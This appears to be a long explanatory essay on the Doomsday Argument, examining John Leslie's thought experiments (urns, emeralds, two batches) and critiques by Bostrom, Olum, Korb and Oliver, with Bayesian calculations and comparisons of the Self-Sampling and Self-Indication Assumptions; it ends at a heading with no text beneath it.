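# John Leslie's thought experiments for the Doomsday Argument, and his critics

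## What does the Doomsday Argument claim, and what was Leslie testing?

According to the Doomsday Argument, our early place among all humans should raise our credence (our degree of belief, measured as a probability) that few humans will ever live. Something like 60 billion people have lived so far. If humanity survives for millions of years, or settles the galaxy, they will be a minute fraction of all the people who ever live, and anyone alive today will have lived exceptionally early. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, today's people will have had a fairly ordinary place in the sequence, since roughly one in ten of all humans so far is alive now.

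The cosmologist Brandon Carter had the idea first, around the early 1980s, but did not publish it then. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, heard rumours of the argument from the physicist Frank Tipler and published the first clear statement of it in 1989. Carter saw it as an application of his "anthropic principle", under which a reasoner spreads prior probability evenly over all observers comparable with oneself. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, a 2004 talk, he calls it a "rather obvious conclusion" that we were probably not born at an exceptionally early stage of our civilisation. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III published an independent version in 1993 that estimates how much longer a thing will last from how long it has already lasted, without explicitly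 using prior probabilities.

### Two urns

Bostrom's chapter introduces the reasoning with a case nobody disputes. Two urns look alike, but one holds ten balls, numbered from 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin toss determines which urn a man gets. He draws a ball from it at random, and it is number 7. How confident should he be that he has the urn with ten balls?

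Bayes' theorem answers this. It takes the probability of a hypothesis before some piece of evidence (the prior) and returns its probability once the evidence is in (the posterior). For two rival hypotheses H and K, and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ ( P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | K) × P(K) )

Here P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true. The chance of drawing ball 7 is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000,000 from the large one, and each urn has a prior probability of one half. The theorem gives the small urn a probability of 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.0000005), or 99.999%.

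The same calculation is easier to follow in odds, which the philosopher of science Elliott Sober uses in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the prior odds are even and the ratio is 100,000, the posterior odds are 100,000 to 1.

Drawing ball 7 shifts the odds because it is far more improbable on one hypothesis than on the other. Bostrom (1996) points out in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* that improbability alone would not shift them. This answers the beginner's objection that an unlikely number proves nothing because every ball is an unlikely draw from a big urn.

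### From balls to birth ranks

Now put people in place of balls. A person's birth rank is his or her place in the order of all human births, about 60 billion for people alive at the start of this century. Suppose that only two hypotheses are open. On FEW, 200 billion humans will ever have lived; on MANY, 200 trillion. Suppose also that the ordinary evidence about war, disease, asteroids and the like, with birth rank left out of account, gives FEW a prior of 5% and MANY 95%. If a person is equally likely to hold any rank in the sequence, then:

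P(FEW | rank) = (1/200 billion × 0.05) ÷ (1/200 billion × 0.05 + 1/200 trillion × 0.95) ≈ 98%

The odds in favour of FEW change from 1 to 19 to about 53 to 1, because MANY contains a thousand times as many people. The physicist Ken Olum, who rejects the argument, sets out the same calculation with the same totals in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). The ratio is the same even though nobody knows their exact rank, because the evidence "I am among the first 200 billion" is certain if FEW is true and has a one in a thousand chance if MANY is true.

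The unusual part of the argument is the two fractions, 1/200 billion and 1/200 trillion. Bayes' theorem is not controversial, and the priors are ordinary estimates of risk. With the urns, the fractions are justified because somebody drew a ball at random. But nobody drew a human being at random from the whole of human history, as George Sowers later objected. Bostrom's reconstruction instead bases the fractions on the Self-Sampling Assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all actual observers in one's reference class. If that class consists of all humans, and there will be N of them, the chance of having any given birth rank up to N is 1/N.

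Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, isolate this step as their "Assumption 1" and apply it to many hypotheses about the total number of humans who will ever live, instead of two. They eliminate every total smaller than one's own birth rank, divide the prior probability of each remaining total N by N, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This always makes the larger remaining totals less probable relative to the smaller ones. The step treats only a person's birth rank as random, not their other characteristics. Some of those characteristics are correlated with birth rank, since someone who reads English could hardly have been the first human. Kopf and colleagues provisionally accept Leslie's answer that one should identify the observer by features uncorrelated with birth rank.

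Leslie's wording is looser than this. In a 1990 passage that Bostrom and Sober reproduce, he recommends thinking of one's position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical" when there is no evidence to the contrary. *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a hostile review in the London Review of Books of Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*, shows why that is a poor guide. If an urn holds either 20 names or 40, and yours is the 20th drawn, your place would be thoroughly typical among 40, yet the draw doubles the odds that there are only 20. I think this criticism is right about the wording, but it doesn't affect the calculation, which uses the ratio of the two chances and doesn't depend on typicality.

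The 98% also depends on which observers one chooses to include in the reference class, such as whether descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence count as human. Bostrom's chapter reports that Leslie, in *The End of the World*, allowed one to draw the class more or less as one likes, provided one adjusts the priors to match. Bostrom gives a good counterexample. Suppose you are sure that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you give a 25% chance to this happening before 2100. Reasoning as a random human then gives a different posterior from reasoning as a random member of the Crick-and-Watson group. Adjusting the priors can't remove the difference, because both calculations concern the same event and start from the same 25%.

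### A shift, not a forecast

The argument supports a shift in any estimate of the risk of early extinction, not the 98% figure itself. Leslie wrote in 1990 that it was, strictly speaking, "only for a shift", and Sober quotes this remark in support of the same reading. The resulting probability depends on the prior. With the totals above, a prior of 50% for FEW becomes 99.9%, one in a thousand becomes about 50%, and one in a million becomes only about 0.1%. Sober illustrates the role of the prior with a noise in the attic. The hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there makes the noise certain, but few people would call the hypothesis probable, because its prior is so low.

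Leslie's own figures were lower than 98%. In a newspaper article, *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) puts the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5% on the ordinary evidence and 40% after taking the Doomsday Argument into account. That multiplies the odds by about 13, not 1,000. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because "extinction within five centuries" and its denial each cover many possible totals, and the article gives no calculation for the 40%.

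The form of the prior matters as well as its size. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* starts from even odds between totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, for which the simple calculation gives the smaller total a probability of 99.9%. It then replaces the 50% prior with uncertainty about what proportion of human-like species die out early. If every proportion is equally credible, the posterior for early extinction is about 86%. If middling proportions are more credible than extreme ones, it can be as low as 66%, and if the extremes are more credible, it can reach 97%. Each of these priors averages 50%, so the probability of early extinction rises in every case.

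FEW also concerns the number of births, not dates. A much smaller population could last for a very long time without reaching 200 billion births, and Carter allows for a gradual decline in numbers as an alternative to catastrophe. Bostrom's chapter adds the possibility that humans turn into "posthumans" who fall outside the reference class. In that case, FEW could be true without any disaster.

Leslie also conceded that the argument is considerably weaker if the world is indeterministic, so that the total number of humans is not yet settled, as Franceschi (2009) explains in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*. A variant of the urn case in Franceschi's paper shows why. Ten balls go into an urn and somebody tosses a coin. You draw ball 5. Another 990 balls then go in, but only if the coin landed heads. Your draw is no evidence about the coin, because you were drawing from the same ten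 balls either way. Olum suspects that a similar difficulty lies behind Leslie's concession. If an experimenter fills numbered rooms before an undetermined coin toss decides how many rooms there will be, the experimenter cannot give you an equal chance of landing in each.

Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, describes the world as "probably indeterministic" and holds that even a weakened form of the argument should make people more reluctant to expect a very long future. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, concedes more, allowing that in a non-deterministic world the argument may fail to deliver a strongly pessimistic conclusion. Bostrom, in a footnote to his chapter, denies that indeterminism weakens it seriously. On Leslie's own view of the world, however, the 98% must be lowered, and he does not say by how much in either passage.

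### Why test it with invented cases

Leslie published "Testing the Doomsday Argument" in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 1994, the date given in the notes to his 2008 paper. The cases credited to him here come from his other writings and from authors who report them, not from the 1994 paper. Thought experiments appear throughout those writings, including one about emeralds and one about humans who arrive in two batches.

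Leslie uses stories to test a claim about human extinction because no observation available now could check the 98%, and the disputed fractions concern what a person ought to believe. An invented case can be small enough that the right credence is obvious, or that bets would reveal a wrong one. People who accept a pattern of reasoning in such a case owe an explanation if they reject it in the human case.

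Bostrom's chapter applies the method to a Mr Simpson, who draws ball 7 and still insists that the small urn and the large urn are equally likely. Simpson accepts Bayes' theorem but denies that the chance of drawing ball 7 was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. The way to answer him is to ask what chances he would have given after the draw but before he looked at the number. If he says "one in ten" and "one in a million", he is already committed to a 99.999% probability that the ball came from the small urn.

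The amnesia chamber applies the same test to birth rank. Leslie discusses the case in *The End of the World*, and Bostrom sets it out in his 1996 paper. You sit in isolation, ignorant of your rank, and consider FEW and MANY equally probable. If you learned that your rank was higher than the total number of people on FEW, that would prove MANY. Learning that your rank is low enough to fit both hypotheses must therefore count for FEW, because such a rank is certain on FEW and less than certain on MANY. This establishes the direction of the shift, but calculating its size still requires the Self-Sampling Assumption or something like it.

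Real people have never sat in such a chamber. In 1996 Bostrom thought this made no essential difference, because it doesn't matter when one acquired the evidence as long as one has taken it fully into account. By 2002 he was more cautious. He argues in his chapter that to show that a sceptic must accept the Doomsday Argument, one needs a situation in which the sceptic knows everything relevant that he knows now except his birth rank, and it is unclear whether any such situation exists. Bostrom tries to construct one by supposing that there are a million other intelligent species, so that nobody knows his or her rank among all observers. This fails because the sceptic still knows that he is roughly the 60 billionth *human* and can refuse to treat that position as random. Bostrom calls this a loose end, and because of it one could accept every verdict about the urns and still reject the Doomsday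 Argument.

The following critics challenged the argument in general, not necessarily the 1994 paper. Korb and Oliver criticized it in *Mind* in 1998, and Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* divides their criticism into five objections and answers each. Sowers's criticism followed in 2002. Neither side disputes Bayes' theorem, so the objections must concern the probabilities used in it, or the analogy between a person and a drawn ball that is supposed to justify those probabilities.

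## What do Leslie's thought experiments show?

Two of Leslie's cases, one about emeralds and the other about people reared in two batches, answer particular objections to treating one's birth rank as a random draw. Both answers are good. But in both cases the same number of people exist whichever hypothesis is true, whereas the Doomsday Argument is about how many people there will be.

### Emeralds

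Some critics hold that one's reference class should not include people who live at other times. Mark Greenberg argued in 1999 that we are necessarily alive when we consider our position in history, so the class excludes everyone who is not alive now. Bostrom quotes this objection in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*.

Leslie's emeralds case comes from *The End of the World*, and Bostrom reproduces it in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. In one century, three people each receive an emerald. Several centuries later, when a completely different set of humans is alive, five thousand people each receive one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you live in. Leslie advises betting on the later one, because if every recipient bet on the earlier century, five thousand would lose and only three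 would win. The matching credence that you live in the later century is 5000/5003, or 99.94%.

This answers Greenberg's objection. Anyone who considers the question is alive in a particular century, but may not know which one. A recipient who left the other group out of the reference class would assign zero probability to being in that group, even though a calendar might show a minute later that they are.

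Bostrom uses a case of his own to show that the number of winners doesn't justify the credence by itself. A hundred prisoners are in separate cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, and each guesses the colour of his or her own cell. If they all guess blue, ninety are right, but all hundred would be right if they followed a list that gave the correct guess for each prisoner by name. They couldn't use such a list, because they couldn't tell it from the incorrect ones. Counting winners also doesn't show whether the credence should be 90% or complete certainty, since people with either would guess blue.

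Betting prices can distinguish them. Suppose every emerald holder has the same credence p that they live in the later century, and a bookmaker sells each of them, for p pounds, a ticket that pays one pound if they do. Together the holders pay 5,003p pounds and collect 5,000. If p is above 5,000/5,003, they are certain to lose money as a group. If p is lower, the bookmaker can buy the tickets from them at that price instead, and they lose again.

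This assumes that the whole group's winnings are what matters. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that "pure" credences about who or where one is only encode practical goals, so rationality doesn't dictate them. *Questioning Self-Location*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives an example with duplicates of one person. Someone who wants to maximise winnings over all the duplicates should give each an equal credence, while someone who wants to benefit only those without red hair should divide their credence among them alone. This dependence on goals limits what betting can prove. It's a weaker reason to doubt the 90% in the prison case, which most people Bostrom asked accepted without any argument about bets.

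Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, question equal credences for a different reason. If cosmology implied that most observers with your evidence were short-lived hallucinating brains, equal credences would require you either to reject the cosmology or to conclude that you are probably hallucinating too. They examine a rule that gives deceived observers less probability than undeceived ones, but find that it also has puzzling consequences, such as unequal prior probabilities for the two sides of a fair coin. Leslie's emerald holders don't know the date, but they aren't deceived, so his verdict holds under either rule.

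### Two batches

Korb and Oliver object that it is "beyond far fetched" to think of anyone as a uniformly random selection from the whole species. They argue that our bodies have a nearly fixed position in the evolutionary order, because nobody's DNA could precede that of his or her ancestors.

Bostrom grants this but denies that it matters, because his birth rank has the same bearing on humanity's future however he learns it. If a table matched every genome to a birth rank, a DNA test would be another way to learn one's rank, just as he can already infer from his contact lenses that he lives after 1900.

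Leslie's two-batch case addresses the objection more directly. A firm plan calls for rearing three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You learn that you are one of these people, and you know that you are female, but you don't know which sex the plan assigned to the large batch. Suppose you initially consider the two versions of the plan equally likely. Women make up 5,000 of the 5,003 people if the large batch is female, and 3 of the 5,003 if it is male, so:

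P(large batch female | you are female) = (5000/5003 × 1/2) ÷ (5000/5003 × 1/2 + 3/5003 × 1/2) = 5000/5003 ≈ 99.94%

If everyone in the experiment bets that the large batch is of their own sex, five thousand win and three lose. If they all refuse to reason this way because their genes determined their sex, Bostrom calculates that an average of 2,501.5 win and the same number lose. He remarks that Korb and Oliver "unfortunately do not attempt to criticize or discuss" the case.

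The woman's genes made her female, and perhaps she could not have been anyone in the male batch, but her sex is still evidence about the plan. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a 2024 article in *Synthese*, explains why with the example of a poker player who believes that everything happens necessarily. If this player gets ten royal flushes in a row, you should suspect cheating even if you share the belief, because it was very improbable beforehand that ten royal flushes would be the necessary result. Likewise, even if you could not have been born at any other time, it may be improbable, before you know the date, that you would be born so early. The genes objection confuses these two kinds of possibility, and Leslie's case is a fair answer to it.

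### Choosing a reference class

Neither case settles how wide the reference class should be. Leslie let people draw it more or less as they liked, and thought that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom illustrates this with an urn of numbered balls in various colours, where you want to know how many are red. Red shades into orange and pink, but the vagueness does no harm, because you can decide which shades to count, check whether the ball you drew has one of them, and calculate as before. Somebody who also counts the pink balls is asking a different question, not making a mistake. Leslie treated the choice of which descendants to count in the same way.

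Bostrom objects that this freedom leads to absurd results. If the reference class is everyone born on the same day as you or later, you are among its first members, so you should apparently expect it to be small and humanity to end soon. Leslie replied that the prior probability of humanity ending in the week of your birth was tiny, so no frightening conclusion follows. That reply may work for this hypothesis, but it doesn't work in general, as the Crick-and-Watson example showed.

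In another of Bostrom's examples, a woman with haemophilia wonders whether gene therapy will eliminate the condition long before humanity dies out. If it does, there will be fewer haemophiliacs after her, so her place among all haemophiliacs will be less unusually early. Leslie's rule would therefore give her a special reason to expect the therapy to succeed, which is hard to believe.

When the number of observers is the same on every hypothesis, the choice of reference class often makes no difference. If polar bears occupy ten of the ninety blue cells in Bostrom's prison, a prisoner who knows he isn't a bear should assign a probability of 80/90 to being in a blue cell, whether or not bears count as observers. Olum describes a case where the choice does matter. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You know that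 you are one of the humans, but the probability of heads still depends on whether chimpanzees have the mental capacities to belong in your reference class. It is 99% if they do and 50% if they don't.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that the problem is only apparent, provided the class is large enough. In their example, Alice knows that she was born in Wales but knows nothing about how the populations of Wales and the United States compare. Her birthplace supports each hypothesis about the two populations in proportion to the share of the total it assigns to Wales. If all shares were equally credible at first, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Widening the class to the United Kingdom and North America only multiplies this share by another unknown share.

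The example has the same structure as Leslie's two batches, since Alice learns about a proportion and not, at least directly, about a total. The argument is less successful with Olum's chimpanzees, where the coin determines both the total and the human share of it, and the two classes still give 99% and 50%. Requiring the class to be "large enough" for the question selects one of these answers without showing that the choice is harmless.

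### When the total is unknown

In Leslie's emerald example, exactly 5,003 people receive emeralds, and his two-batch plan produces the same number of people whichever sex is in the majority. Bostrom notes that the number of observers is fixed in this way in all his examples up to this point, including Leslie's, and that a "key new element" enters when the number depends on which hypothesis is true.

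A variant of the two-batch case, constructed here and not taken from Leslie, isolates the difference. A fair coin decides how much of the plan goes ahead. On tails, the firm rears only the first batch of three. On heads, it rears all 5,003. You know these rules, and you then learn that you are in the first batch. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the chance of being in that batch is 1 on tails and 3/5003 on heads, so:

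P(tails | first batch) = 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 3/5003) = 5003/5006 ≈ 99.94%

This is the Doomsday Argument in miniature, with tails in the place of FEW and heads in the place of MANY.

A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, gives a different result. Under this rule, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Before you learn your batch, the odds of tails against heads are therefore 3 to 5,003. Learning that you are in the first batch multiplies those odds by 5003/3, which makes them even, so the probability of tails is one half.

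| What you are estimating | People who exist | Self-Sampling Assumption alone | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batches: the large batch has your sex | 5,003 either way | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Coin variant, batch unknown: tails | 3 or 5,003 | 50% | 0.06% |
| Coin variant, first batch: tails | 3 or 5,003 | 99.94% | 50% |

In the original two-batch case, the Self-Indication Assumption boosts both hypotheses equally, so it doesn't change their probabilities. Someone can therefore accept everything Leslie says about the batches and the emeralds, add the Self-Indication Assumption, and still reject the Doomsday Argument.

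Betting doesn't help Leslie in the variant either. Three first-batch people exist in every run, and the coin lands tails in about half of the runs, so over many runs first-batch people who bet on tails win about half the time. At odds that match a credence of 5003/5006, they would lose heavily. Leslie was aware of this kind of result, and Olum quotes him as saying that in such cases "we must reject the intuition" that probabilities should match the bets that would win most over infinitely many repetitions.

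In Leslie's partial defense, the repeated experiment is not quite the same problem as the single one. If all the runs take place in one world, batches of both sizes exist, and even the Self-Sampling Assumption gives a first-batch person a probability of about one half for tails. But in a single run, all three first-batch people are right or wrong together, so there is no majority of winners to appeal to, which is awkward for Leslie because his emerald argument relied on counting winners.

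### Two shifts that cancel

The even odds in the variant result from a cancellation that holds for any total N. The Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the prior by N, and the 1/N chance of having a particular birth rank cancels that factor. In the earlier example, where the odds in favour of FEW were 1 to 19, taking one's existence into account changes them to 1 to 19,000. Learning that one is among the first 200 billion changes them back to 1 to 19, so the probability of FEW is again 5% rather than 98%.

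Dennis Dieks first used this idea against the Doomsday Argument in 1992, and Kopf and colleagues proved in 1994 that the cancellation is exact. They compare it with choosing a house on either a short road or a long one. If you choose a house at random from all the houses, it is probably on the long road. If you then learn that it is the fifth from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has one fifth house.

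Leslie objected that this way of thinking treats us as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", with better chances the more bodies there would be. Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, makes almost the same complaint about supporters of the Doomsday Argument. They assume that they would have existed somewhere in human history and spread their credence over the people they might have been, which Hanson finds hard to justify without souls waiting for God to choose their bodies. The complaint therefore doesn't favour either assumption.

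Hanson also replies to the amnesia chamber. A touring musician wakes up in a hotel room and can't remember who he is. Only a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but they spend three times as many days in hotel rooms on tour as the others. He should therefore put his chance of a lasting career at one half. Hanson thinks that people who had forgotten their place in history should likewise be more optimistic about humanity than the ordinary evidence warrants, and that learning of their low birth rank would only cancel the extra optimism.

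But both kinds of musician exist, and so do both roads. These analogies have the same weakness as Leslie's emeralds, because people who disagree about the Self-Indication Assumption can agree about all of them.

Olum addresses the disagreement more directly with two versions of an experiment. An experimenter has a large pool of volunteers and tosses a coin. She fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks the volunteers at random, being picked is evidence for tails, and then finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the probability of heads back to one half. If she had instead decided to include you however the coin landed, being picked is not evidence for either result, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99% probable.

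Olum and Bostrom disagree about which version resembles coming into existence. Olum chooses the random one. He argues that the experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, so on tails at least 990 others would have no guarantee, whereas real people are all in the same position. Bostrom replies that a volunteer can find out that she wasn't picked, but nobody can find out that he doesn't exist. Each identifies a real difference between the experiment and ordinary life, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

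### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to the Self-Indication Assumption is a case where no doomsday shift cancels its effect. In 2100, physicists have two equally well-supported theories of the universe. On one there are a trillion trillion observers, and on the other a trillion times as many. A simple experiment would decide between them, but a philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because the assumption already makes the theory with more observers about a trillion times more likely. Nobody knows their birth rank among all observers in the universe, so there is no doomsday shift to restore the even odds. Bostrom adds that the same reasoning would make it certain that the universe is infinite and has infinitely many observers, if that had any positive prior probability.

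Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were about equally likely beforehand. He suggests they may not have been, because a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, answer that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. They also change the example so that the two universes are the same size but one has a trillion times more observers per unit of volume. The philosopher bets on the crowded universe and loses when an experiment favours the sparse one. Because the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of error, he still gives the sparse universe a probability of only about one in a million and accepts the same bet again.

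Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, agrees that the philosopher is completely unreasonable but defends the Self-Indication Assumption. Monton knows that he was alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during a certain minute in April 2002. If the rival theories agree about how many people were there then, the probability of being that person is 1/N on each theory, where N is the total number of people according to that theory. The doomsday shift therefore applies without any knowledge of birth rank, and it cancels the philosopher's preference for the theory with more people.

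This depends heavily on the stipulation that the theories agree about the region. If a universe with more observers is more likely to contain such a street and such a person, the advantage returns. Brewer and colleagues calculate an effect of this kind for Alice, who takes into account only that someone with exactly her memories exists somewhere. If her priors are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, she becomes 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, without looking at any other planet.

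They avoid this by adding a second factor, the chance of being Alice among all the observers who exist. Her existence then counts only against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers. But this leaves the factor of 1/N in the Doomsday Argument, and in the coin variant their rule gives tails a probability of 5003/5006. They even accept that the last human alive should take being last as evidence that fewer people had lived before, though they expect historical evidence to outweigh it.

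Some astrobiologists now apply the Self-Indication Assumption to the real universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that the assumption favours a universe crowded with civilisations, which appears to conflict with the fact that we see none. Supporters of the assumption would need something that suppresses observers, and the paper counts this as tacit support for its own model of destructive "infections". This reasoning is uncomfortably close to the presumptuous philosopher's, because part of the case for a physical process comes from an assumption about what one's own existence implies.

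Rejecting the Self-Indication Assumption also has consequences that are hard to accept. In the *Synthese* article's example, a device will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. Humanity faces few other threats and will otherwise have a vast number of descendants. With the totals from FEW and MANY, the Self-Sampling Assumption raises the probability of 47 from 2% to about 95%, before the device has produced any number. According to the article, any view other than the Self-Indication Assumption leads to conclusions like this. Bostrom and Ćirković disagree. They hold that one can reject both the Self-Indication Assumption and the Doomsday Argument by letting the reference class vary with a person's situation.

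## Do Korb and Oliver's statistical objections succeed?

If the Doomsday Argument is bad statistics, there is no need to settle the dispute over the Self-Indication Assumption. Korb and Oliver (1998) tried to show that the argument is bad statistics in *A Refutation of the Doomsday Argument*. Besides their objection about genes, they raised four others, which Bostrom answered in *Mind* the following year. Korb and Oliver's words below are as Bostrom quotes them.

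### A track record barely better than chance

Korb and Oliver make the modest demand that a good method of inductive reasoning be a better guide to the truth than tossing a coin. They imagine a population that dies out after 1,000 people. Each person applies the Doomsday Argument by guessing that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. The 501 people from number 500 onwards are right, and the 499 before them are wrong. Korb and Oliver call this "a lousy track record for an inductive inference schema".

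Bostrom replies that 501 is still better than chance. The margin is small because the example has people bet on the boldest claim they would accept at even odds. More cautious guesses are right more often. If everyone guesses that the total is at most three times their rank, 667 of the thousand are right, and if everyone guesses at most thirty times their rank, 967 are.

In their rejoinder, *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'* (1999), Korb and Oliver point out that increasing the population can make the advantage as small as one likes. This is true of the rule they chose, under which 500,001 people in a population of a million would guess correctly. But the three-times rule is right about two thirds of the time, and the thirty-times rule about 29 times in 30, however large the population is. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom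 answers that the rejoinder misses the point, because people who bet at the worst odds they would accept should expect to gain almost nothing.

Korb and Oliver also compare the case to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who takes them but together guarantee a loss. They say believers in the Doomsday Argument might protect themselves by declining some bets, but the believers' principles would still be a bad guide to betting. Bostrom answers that the victim of a Dutch book is bound to lose, while the believers in this example come out slightly ahead. It's also hard to see how their principles misled them, since someone who considers a guess worth an even bet is about 50% confident in it, and these guesses are right about 50% of the time.

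The twice-your-rank rule belongs to Gott's version of the argument, not Leslie's, which gives no odds until somebody supplies a prior. Kopf and colleagues report that Gott later said his reasoning assumed a vague prior, equivalent to making the probability of each total N proportional to 1/N. With that prior, their formulas give a probability of about 1/2 that the total is at most twice one's rank, 2/3 for three times and 29/30 for thirty times. People who know something about asteroids or nuclear weapons can use a better prior.

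The objection fails, but the track record gives Leslie little support either. The proportion of people who guess correctly is the same in every large population, and those who guess wrong are all born early. A Cro-Magnon who used the Doomsday Argument would have been wrong about humanity. Bostrom thinks this is no objection, since 90% of all humans will be right if they all guess that they are not in the first tenth. But people who doubt that they are a random member of that whole group have no reason to take its success rate as their own chance of being right.

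### A sample of one

A person's birth rank is a single observation, and Korb and Oliver call a sample of one "catastrophically" small. They argue that the prior will dominate any calculation based on so little data, unless one imposes "extreme artificial constraints" on the hypotheses. They accept Bostrom's result for the two urns but think it depends on allowing only two possibilities.

A single observation can outweigh a prior if it favours a hypothesis strongly enough. A birth rank favours a smaller total over a larger one by the ratio of the larger to the smaller. For FEW and MANY that ratio is 1,000, enough to overcome any prior odds below 1,000 to 1 against FEW. If the rival totals were 200 billion and 400 billion, the ratio would be only 2. Prior odds of 19 to 1 against the smaller total would fall to 9.5 to 1, and the prior would indeed dominate.

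The shift can be large even with more than two hypotheses. Suppose there are ten possible totals, from 100 billion to 10²⁰, each ten times the one before, and each has a prior of 10%. A birth rank of 60 billion raises the probability of the smallest total from 10% to 90%.

Bostrom proves more generally that, for any list of hypotheses with non-zero priors, a suitable observation can make even the least probable one nearly certain. For example, people who discovered that their birth rank was 200 billion could rule out every smaller total. This refutes the claim that the prior always dominates, but it doesn't show that our actual birth rank is such an observation. A rank of about 60 billion can't favour one total over another by more than the ratio between them, unless it rules one of them out.

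Bradley and Fitelson prefer to state the Doomsday Argument in terms of how strongly a birth rank supports each hypothesis. One advantage, they note, is that the list of hypotheses can then be infinite.

### Adding more hypotheses

Korb and Oliver say that if the expected number of humans (the average of the possible totals, weighted by their probabilities) seems uncomfortably small, we can raise it "simply by considering larger hypothesis spaces". In their example, the total could be any whole number of billions from 1 to 2,048, all equally probable at first, and you are the 60 billionth human. After the Doomsday Argument is applied, the expected number is 562 billion, more than nine times the number of people born so far. A higher upper limit would make it larger.

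Bostrom replies that this problem isn't specific to the Doomsday Argument. Anyone who feared extinction during the Cuban missile crisis could have made the danger look negligible by adding larger totals to their list. The prior has to come from evidence about actual threats, and it should be the same whether or not someone accepts the Doomsday Argument. This fully answers the objection as Korb and Oliver state it.

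Their example might still suggest that the shift is too small to matter. Bostrom denies this too, and calculates that the argument reduces the expected population by over 43%, from 994 billion to 562 billion. But these figures measure different quantities. The 994 billion, which his later chapter calculates as (2,048 billion − 60 billion) / 2, is the expected number of humans still to be born, whereas the 562 billion includes the 60 billion who have already lived. Once your birth rank has ruled out totals below 60 billion, the expected total before the Doomsday Argument is 1,054 billion. The argument therefore reduces the expected total by 47%, and the expected number of future humans by about half, from 994 billion to 502 billion.

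The correction helps Bostrom's case, and the risk of early extinction rises by more than these percentages show. With the same prior, the probability that no more than 200 billion humans will ever live rises from 7% to 34%.

Hanson cited a technical report by Oliver and Korb as showing that, with a uniform prior, a low birth rank changes the expected total by less than a factor of ten. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, a message to a mailing list, replied that this holds only in special cases. If every total up to some limit U is equally probable, the expected total is about U/2 before the argument and roughly U/log U after it, so the ratio between them has no upper bound. Keeping the birth rank at 60 billion and raising Korb and Oliver's limit gives these results:

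| Largest total allowed | Expected total before the argument | Expected total after it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.048 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 47% |
| 20.48 trillion | 10.3 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 66% |
| 2,048 trillion | 1,024 trillion | 196 trillion | 81% |

As Korb and Oliver say, a larger set of hypotheses raises the expected total, but it also increases the Doomsday Argument's effect. The effect grows slowly. A tenfold reduction requires a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ people, so Hanson's remark is true unless one takes seriously the possibility of an enormous population, such as one spread across the galaxy.

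Bostrom rejects the uniform prior anyway. He thinks the total number of humans is much more likely to lie between 100 and 200 billion than in an equally wide band just above 10²⁰, and this seems right. But a more realistic prior doesn't guarantee a larger shift. Kopf and colleagues consider priors in which the probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N^s, up to a limit far above one's own rank. The uniform prior is the case where s = 0.

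Suppose the limit is 600 trillion and the birth rank is again 60 billion. If s = 1.5, Kopf and colleagues' formulas give an expected total of 6 trillion before the Doomsday Argument and about 180 billion after it. If s = 3, the expected total falls only from 120 billion to 90 billion, because anyone with that prior already expected humanity to end soon. If s is negative, larger totals are more probable than smaller ones, and the expected total stays close to the limit even after the argument. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the argument greatly reduces the expected total only when s is between 0 and 2. One needs the argument to conclude that humanity will probably end soon only when s is between 1 and 2.

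Korb and Oliver are right that the prior matters a great deal, but Leslie could agree. Bostrom reports that Leslie, who firmly believed in the Doomsday Argument, still gave humanity a 70% chance of colonising the galaxy.

### Dying before the end of the article

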